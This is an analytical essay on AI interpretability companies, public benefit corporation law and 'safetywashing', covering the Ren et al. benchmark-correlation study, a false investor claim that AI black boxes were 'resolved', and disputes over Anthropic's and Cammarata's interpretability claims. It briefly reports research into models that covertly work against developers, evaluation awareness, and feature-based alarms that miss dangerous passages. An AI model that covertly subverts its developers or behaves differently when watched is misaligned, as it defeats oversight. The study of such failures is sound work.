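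| Supplier | Early work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Feature steering for language models | Science, monitoring and tools for training |
| Tilde | Sieve, for controlling models with SAEs | Infrastructure for training interpretability models cheaply |
| Leap Labs | General interpretability tools | Automated scientific discovery |
| Guide Labs | A language model designed to be steerable | Continued with models built to be interpretable |
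| Apollo Research | Tests for deception, and interpretability research | Tests for models that covertly work against developers |
| Transluce | Tools for describing and steering neurons | Analysing agents' behaviour and checking safety evaluations |
| Neuronpedia | A public website for exploring features | The same, with free steering |

Goodfire gave the most direct technical reason for its change when Deng admitted to Latent Space that steering had fallen short of prompting and fine-tuning. The same problem could explain why Tilde also stopped selling control over outputs after working with SAEs, but weak demand could explain it equally well.

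Leap Labs is closer to what the incentive argument predicts. It moved from general-purpose interpretability tools to scientific discovery, which has paying customers and little direct connection to AI safety. Goodfire's work on genomics and materials is similar. But scientific models can also be useful for testing interpretability, because researchers can sometimes check a finding in a laboratory. A supplier might therefore choose them for scientific reasons too.

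Transluce is the most useful comparison because it has no product revenue to pursue, yet it also moved from studying models' internals towards studying their behaviour. In its first assessment at OpenAI, it will examine the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests. Apollo has also concentrated on behaviour. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.

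If nonprofits and companies both moved away from steering, paying customers can't be the whole explanation. Nonprofits also face outside pressure, since their donors may prefer visible results and AI labs can decide what outside researchers get to see. But Neuronpedia kept offering feature steering for free after Goodfire withdrew its version, which suggests that commercial pressure does matter. A nonprofit can keep a research tool that has too few paying users to make much sense as a product.

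### What public benefit status requires

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Ho recommended in 2023 for companies with a mission of building safe AI. He thought stronger safety-oriented governance might be better, but he expected investors to avoid unusual structures after the fight over control of OpenAI that November. He also saw little benefit in such structures for companies that posed no great risk themselves.

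Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, has the best-known law for this kind of company. The law requires the company to name a public benefit in its charter. Directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit.

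The law gives directors wide freedom to strike this balance. It doesn't require a company to put its mission ahead of profit, spend a minimum share of its budget on it, or turn down any particular customer. By default, the company doesn't have to publish its report or have an outsider check it. Shareholders who together hold a large enough stake, usually 2 percent, can sue to enforce the duty, but customers, employees and the public can't.

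The status does help directors defend a decision to give up some profit for the mission, such as refusing a lucrative contract or publishing a safety method that a competitor could copy. But investors who want growth can still push them to choose profit instead.

In its August 2024 press release, Goodfire dedicated itself to "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems" and said it aimed to reduce catastrophic risks. Studying a DNA model or how an image model draws a cat serves the first aim. If the charter is worded as broadly, Goodfire could move most of its researchers to science or product work and still be faithful to its stated purpose.

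### How to tell customer pressure from other causes

Technical disappointment could have caused much of the change at Goodfire even without pressure from customers. Astral Codex Ten describes how early excitement about SAE-type methods faded in 2024 and 2025. Methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, and different teams got different maps of the same model. Features were also less specific than they had seemed. One labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to God. In practical uses such as lie detection, these methods generally did no better than simpler ones.

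The two causes are also connected. If steering had controlled models better than prompts did, more customers would have wanted it, and Goodfire might still be selling it. So the end of Ember shows that the product disappointed, but it doesn't show whether serving customers draws researchers away from safety work.

The order of events inside a supplier would help explain why it stopped a safety project. If its researchers had good results and it stopped the project because nobody would pay for it, that would be strong evidence of customer pressure. If the experiments failed first and the contracts came later, technical disappointment would be the better explanation. Project records could show this order, but a list of publications can't.

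A supplier could also publish the share of research time that goes to customer contracts, to safety work without a customer, and to basic research. Even rough yearly figures would be more informative than the number of papers. The categories would need consistent definitions, since a company could otherwise count every monitoring contract as safety research.

Another check would be whether suppliers keep working on safety problems that have no obvious buyer. Many companies want to stop personal data from leaking, but few would pay for a better test of whether a model hides its motives. Goodfire's work on evaluation awareness is encouraging because it addresses a problem with no obvious buyer. It would be more encouraging if the company kept a larger team on such problems through a year when customers wanted something else.

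Demand for monitoring is currently high because of the incidents of 2026, so Goodfire's commercial and safety interests mostly align. If that demand falls, it will be easier to tell whether product pressure pulls the company away from safety work.

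## Do suppliers and labs gain safety credibility they have not earned?

Suppliers and AI labs have made safety claims that went beyond their evidence, but there is little evidence that they gained much by it. The most clearly false claim about interpretability came from an investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023 it told politicians in two countries that the AI industry had solved the problem of models being black boxes, and used this claim to argue against regulation.

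### Where the word came from

Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in a LessWrong post, *Safetywashing* (2022), as a counterpart to greenwashing. His main example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl warned that his source was probably hostile to the company.

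Greenwashing can do some good. Scholl guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels help the environment slightly, and that some of the people who post them are sincere. By analogy, a company can safety-wash without lying, and its work can be mildly useful. His AI example was a new company that was training models to use every API in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He thought the project probably did harm, but he had only read the company's website.

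The word seems to be older than Scholl's post *Safetywashing*, since a commenter there remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018. In January 2023 another post, *Beware safety-washing*, made a similar argument, and its author noticed Scholl's only after writing a draft. One reader of the 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the big labs had done something worse, in that their safety teams had left people who worry about human extinction "far too placated."

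Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, offered Scholl a remedy called X-Risk Sheets, questionnaires in which researchers who claim that a paper reduces extinction risk must explain how. Another commenter thought the sheets would make things worse, because a determined researcher could connect almost any AI paper to safety. Hendrycks later helped write a study that used measurements instead of explanations.

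### Do safety benchmarks just measure capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether models score well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and put them in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and calculated:

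capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)_i

PC₁, the first principal component, is the weighted mix of the 12 benchmark scores that varies most across the models. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. The small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56 on it, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

The last step was to check whether a safety benchmark puts the models in the same order as the capabilities score does. For this the researchers used Spearman's correlation, which, if there are no ties, is:

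ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety benchmark. Two models differ by one place each, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and the safety ranking adds little to the capability ranking. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 14 and ρ is 0.3.

The researchers did the same with the amount of computation used to train each model. Two popular benchmarks of alignment with human preferences gave these results for chat models:

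| Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (a language model grades answers to 80 questions) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (people vote between two anonymous models) | 62.1% | 61.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the alignment benchmarks were about as closely related to capability as ordinary capability tests were. A lab could train a bigger model, score higher on MT-Bench and call the result progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, and recommended that the makers of new ones report their correlation with capability.

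A high correlation has other possible explanations. The companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, so capability and safety would rise together even if the safety training caused the safer behaviour. More capable models may also be safer in some ways, such as making fewer careless mistakes. The researchers' point still holds in that case, because the improvement would come without any special safety work.

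Their definition of safety-washing is wider than the usual one. It covers any technique that people mistake for safety research but that improves safety no more than it improves other things. A method that greatly reduced how often a model makes up facts could count if it improved general performance just as much.

The test also misses the kind of safety-washing that customization makes possible. A slider for tone barely affects capability, so the test wouldn't flag it as a capability gain presented as safety. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature, the model even lost general knowledge. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, and the same caution applies to products.

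### Three things to check

Suppliers and labs gain unearned safety credibility only if someone makes a safety claim, an audience believes it, and the evidence does not fully support it. This can happen without bad faith. If nobody believes the claim, the company gains no credibility, whatever it intended.

| Case | Safety claim | Did an audience believe it? | Does the evidence fall short? |
|---|---|---|---|
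| Goodfire on its work, 2024 | Safety is at the core of everything | At least one podcast did | Yes for Ember, less so for later research |
| Dario Amodei on Goodfire, 2025 | Interpretability is among the best bets for making AI understandable and steerable | Probably, but the effect is unknown | Too early to say for the field, but steering was already disappointing |
| Andreessen Horowitz on black boxes, 2023 | Recent advances have resolved the problem | It had prominent signatories, but its effect on lawmakers is unknown | Yes, completely |
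| Anthropic on its SAEs, 2024 | SAEs find interpretable, safety-relevant features in a large model | Yes, and some people believed much more | Yes for practical use at the time |
| Nick Cammarata on neurons, 2026 | Interpretability may be far easier than researchers feared | Some OpenAI staff did | Not settled |

### "At the core of everything we do"

Goodfire wrote in its December 2024 announcement of Ember, "Safety is at the core of everything we do at Goodfire." It mentioned its status as a public benefit corporation in the next sentence and invited researchers to use Ember to speed up alignment research. In a separate safety statement, Goodfire called safety "fundamental to our mission".

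A month earlier, Goodfire was promoting the same technology for brand voice and for chatbots that give angry customers bigger discounts. These uses aren't dangerous, but safety isn't central to them. Goodfire could easily have defended the narrower claim that it wanted some of its products to improve safety.

Some listeners accepted the safety story. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, an interview with Balsam and McGrath, presented Goodfire as lighting the way to AI safety. Goodfire also named Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early users. Readers could easily take that as approval from safety specialists, although an organization can try a tool without endorsing it. There is no public record of a customer choosing Ember because of the safety claim.

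The strongest evidence in Goodfire's favour is that it released its SAEs within weeks of the announcement, as it had promised, which helped researchers who would never pay for Ember. It also did substantial safety research in 2026, but that was more than a year after the claim, and little of the research involved Ember. In 2024 Goodfire was asking for trust in advance, and it did not provide the measurements needed to support its most specific safety promise, that it could make models resist jailbreaks without reducing their performance.

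### Anthropic's investment and Amodei's endorsement

When Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement for the announcement that people's understanding of AI systems had to keep pace with the systems' abilities. He called interpretability "among the best bets" for turning black-box networks into understandable, steerable systems, and a critical foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly. SVDaily published the statement in full.

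Amodei's statement endorses the field. He didn't say that Ember worked, that it gave customers better control of their models, or that Goodfire had made any model safer. The stronger claims came from elsewhere in the announcement. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures said Goodfire was helping businesses "truly understand, guide, and control" their AI, and the announcement promised that users could shape a model's behaviour precisely.

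Goodfire probably gained more from the arrangement than Anthropic did. The company was less than a year old, and the head of a leading lab had publicly associated himself with its product. PYMNTS began its headline with "Anthropic-Backed", though Menlo had led the funding round. Readers who knew Anthropic for its safety research could have assumed that its experts had tested and approved Ember, but this was not in the announcement.

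Anthropic could present itself as a supporter of interpretability outside the company. That image was partly earned, since it had its own large interpretability team and had now put money into someone else's. The amount wasn't in the announcement, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the investment was a serious commitment or a small stake that brought good publicity.

Amodei's "best bets" remark was about the future, so it can't yet be judged right or wrong. His hope for steerable systems was more optimistic than the results at the time, since AxBench and Anthropic's own study of social bias had both found limits to feature steering. Readers would have understood the bet better if the announcement had mentioned either result. As an investor, Anthropic also had a financial interest in Goodfire's success.

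### The letter that called the problem "resolved"

The false claim about black boxes appeared in an open letter to President Biden. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024) dates the letter to 3 November 2023, days after his executive order on AI. The letter acknowledged that supporters of safety rules often cite people's inability to see the logic behind a model's conclusions, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

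Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz signed it, along with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the programmer John Carmack. Press Herald also lists Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral as signatories. Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in written evidence to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models.

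The claim was false, and Carmack and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, both later admitted it. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter. *Lies and deception* (Garrison Lovely and a co-author, 2024) quotes Google DeepMind's head of mechanistic interpretability, who called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus", and reports that Casado still had the letter pinned to his Twitter profile months after he retracted the claim.

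The sentence named no research. It may have been based on *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which Anthropic had published a month before the letter to Biden. That paper used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. This was an important step, but no one could reasonably infer from such a tiny model that researchers understood GPT-4. The better-known work on Claude 3 Sonnet came out six months after the letter, so it can't have been the source.

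Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve the problem either. SCL's *Who's been regulating my AI?*, a legal commentary on the Lords committee's report, says that releasing the parameters "does not demystify the black box". Anyone can download Llama's weights, but interpretability research exists because reading those billions of numbers explains so little about how the model works.

It is unclear whether either government believed the claim. Andreessen Horowitz's *Written evidence on Large Language Models* also argued that academics need open models and that Britain risked falling behind China. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the committee wanted a nuanced approach to open and closed models, a quick review of the security implications, and rules that would support competition. The committee could have recommended all this while still regarding models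 as black boxes.

### Casper's criticism of Anthropic

The letter came up again in May 2024, when Anthropic published its SAE research on Claude 3 Sonnet. The same day, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper wrote in *EIS XIII* (2024) that he was starting to wonder whether safety-washing explained the interpretability team's agenda better than practical safety work did. He thought the experiments were brilliant but objected to how Anthropic presented them and to the lack of useful applications.

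He had published ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier, each with a probability p. Afterwards he gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it achieved and −p for each thing it didn't. This adds up to:

total = number achieved − sum of the probabilities

Casper credited Anthropic with three of the ten achievements, and the total score of −0.74 implies that he had expected about 3.7. The three were exactly the ones he had thought more likely than not. This small disappointment couldn't support a charge of safety-washing by itself.

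Casper's other arguments are stronger. He argued that Anthropic showed selected examples without testing SAEs against other methods on a fixed task, made sweeping claims, such as that SAEs "produce interpretable features for large models", and left out earlier research on how such interpretations can mislead. Anthropic didn't submit the paper to peer review, and its staff promoted it widely while the New York Times ran an article about it. Casper blamed this kind of publicity for a viral claim that interpretability would be solved and AI would be safe, and suggested that it had also contributed to the "resolved" claim.

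The commenter Cody Rushing replied that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done. In the New York Times article, Chris Olah, who led the research, had said many other challenges lay ahead. The paper expressed doubt about whether its measurements captured "the fundamental thing we care about". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with Rushing and blamed Andreessen Horowitz for lying, rather than Anthropic for misleading it.

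Casper accepted these replies as basically fair, but still thought that broad claims had contributed to the misconception. After mentioning the remaining challenges, Olah said that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". A specialist would understand this to mean that SAEs had scaled to a large model, but a member of the public might reasonably think it meant the hard part was over.

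Two months later Olah published "The Next Five Hurdles", about the field's open problems, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024. This supports the defence that he was candid, though far fewer people read a research newsletter than a national newspaper.

Another commenter noticed that some passages clearly about dangerous AI barely activated the feature for it. If so, a safety team that used the feature as an alarm would either miss such passages or have to set the threshold close to zero. Someone else asked whether the steering examples were a practical use. Casper answered that they were a good proof of concept, but that a better experiment would have chosen a set of edits in advance and compared SAEs with fine-tuning or other methods.

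AxBench made this kind of comparison eight months later, and SAE steering did badly, so Casper was right to ask for it. Anthropic has since answered part of his criticism by using SAE features to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was practical safety work with a proper control. The charge that the programme was mainly for show is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but the complaint that the publicity went beyond the evidence was justified.

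### The reception of Cammarata's essay

Goodfire's Nick Cammarata published "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" on 15 October 2026. He argued that most neurons have one understandable function and that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

The best-known evidence was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. According to Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Other neurons seem to pick up related meanings during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

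His figures come from two language models:

| Model | Estimate |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 study | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 study | About 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 study | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron. The sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the jump from 1.7 percent. But a change in what counts as interpretable could explain a lot of it. "V shape" is a broader label than "cat", and a broad enough label fits almost any collection of things. Researchers could test this by writing down the label first and checking whether it predicts which new examples activate the neuron.

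Some people at OpenAI were delighted. One employee, who posts as roon, thought it might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history" and hoped that alignment could now become a normal science. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, posted that this might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. He was more careful in an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, where he wrote that Cammarata might well be wrong, or right about the discovery but wrong about what it means.

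Nanda was less impressed, calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several examples still mixed concepts. Knowing what each neuron responds to also doesn't show what the network does with them. Nanda told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

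Zvi Mowshowitz considered the essay a solid and important contribution, but overstated in places. He pointed out that going from 1.7 to 90 percent was not a like-for-like improvement, and he didn't think the essay gave any reason to expect that anyone would soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment. One onlooker joked that OpenAI staff from outside the field were greeting the essay as the second coming of Christ while interpretability researchers were saying it was fine.

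Much of the excess credit came from readers. Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis and the language-model figures preliminary, and a technical paper was still to come. He labelled as highly speculative the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs. But "already clean" is a bold title, and many more people see a title than read the caveats. The headline of Xataka's Spanish news article *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* said a scientist believed he was about to solve the problem of understanding AI, but the text said he had offered no definitive proof.

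The essay also casts doubt on an earlier success story. Sequoia Capital had promoted its interview with Goodfire's Eric Ho by mentioning "breakthrough results in resolving superposition" with SAEs. Researchers built SAEs to untangle superposition, the packing of concepts that Cammarata disputes. If he is right, superposition was less of a problem than they had thought. Goodfire deserves credit for publishing an argument against a theory behind its first product, but anyone who had admired the company for solving superposition would have to reconsider their reasons.

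### Do such claims move anyone?

There appears to be no published survey or experiment on whether interpretability claims change the decisions of customers, recruits, funders or lawmakers, only indirect evidence.

Goodfire's best-documented sale, to Rakuten, suggests that a working product mattered more to customers than a reputation for safety. Rakuten wanted a filter for personal data and could measure how well it worked. Safety claims may have helped Goodfire get the first meeting, but there is no evidence either way.

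Labs use research to attract recruits. The first item in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 was a list of open jobs in interpretability. But people who read a technical newsletter are probably better than most at spotting exaggerated claims, so the advertisement isn't evidence that exaggeration attracts recruits.

The effect on funders is harder to assess. B Capital took part in the round that Amodei endorsed and led the next one. By then Goodfire also had scientific results and was benefiting from an AI boom, so nobody outside the deal can tell how much his statement influenced the investment. Some safety researchers doubt that labs need this kind of publicity, because supporting more familiar causes can win public goodwill for less money. Others answer that people who worry about extreme risks are few but unusually influential, and include many of the engineers the labs want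 to hire.

The best evidence on lawmakers concerns a different claim, that the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, would kill open-source AI. Andreessen Horowitz made this argument as part of its 2024 campaign against the bill. The bill's author said it had never required developers to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. Lovely and his co-author describe how the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li repeated the firm's argument in *Fortune*, and how Nancy Pelosi then cited Li when explaining her opposition to the bill. OpenAI later cited Pelosi.

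So a false claim about AI can pass from an investor to a scientist to a senior politician. Pelosi might have opposed the bill anyway, and she may have cited the argument without being persuaded by it. No one has traced a similar path from the "resolved" claim, or from Anthropic's publicity, to a law or a vote.

### The case for publicity

One commenter on *EIS XIII* defended Anthropic by arguing that eye-catching results can help a small field grow, and that outsiders could run many of the missing tests but couldn't train SAEs on a model as large as Sonnet. According to Robert Wiblin, interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years amid enormous hype. Some of those researchers have since produced the best criticism of feature steering, including the tests that showed its limits.

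Another commenter thought hype was useful because it attracts critics. It did here, but AxBench didn't test the steering claims until eight months after they were made, and customers could already buy Ember by then.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he might prefer less excitement about this style of research. He thought it was bad for people to overrate a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures. If a lab's managers wrongly think their tools can detect deception, they may release a model they should have held back. Overexcitement also draws people away from other safety work. A researcher who joins a crowded field because of a misleading headline might have done more good in a neglected one.

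The defence works best for demonstrations whose limits are stated openly. Golden Gate Claude brought feature steering to a large audience, and people could enjoy it without believing that it made AI safe. Growth is a much weaker excuse for announcing, without supporting figures, that jailbreak protection has no effect on performance.

### Laws against deceptive AI claims

Some exaggerated claims about AI are illegal. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone was fooled. In 2024 it brought a case against Evolv Technologies over claims about how well its AI-powered scanners detected weapons in schools, and another against IntelliVision for claiming that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias.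 Neither case involved interpretability or a promise to control a language model from the inside. A promise of protection without any loss of performance is specific enough to test, but a statement that safety is at the core of a company's work is probably too vague to break such a law. The "resolved" letter was the most clearly false, but it would be the hardest to challenge because lobbying a president is political speech, not advertising.
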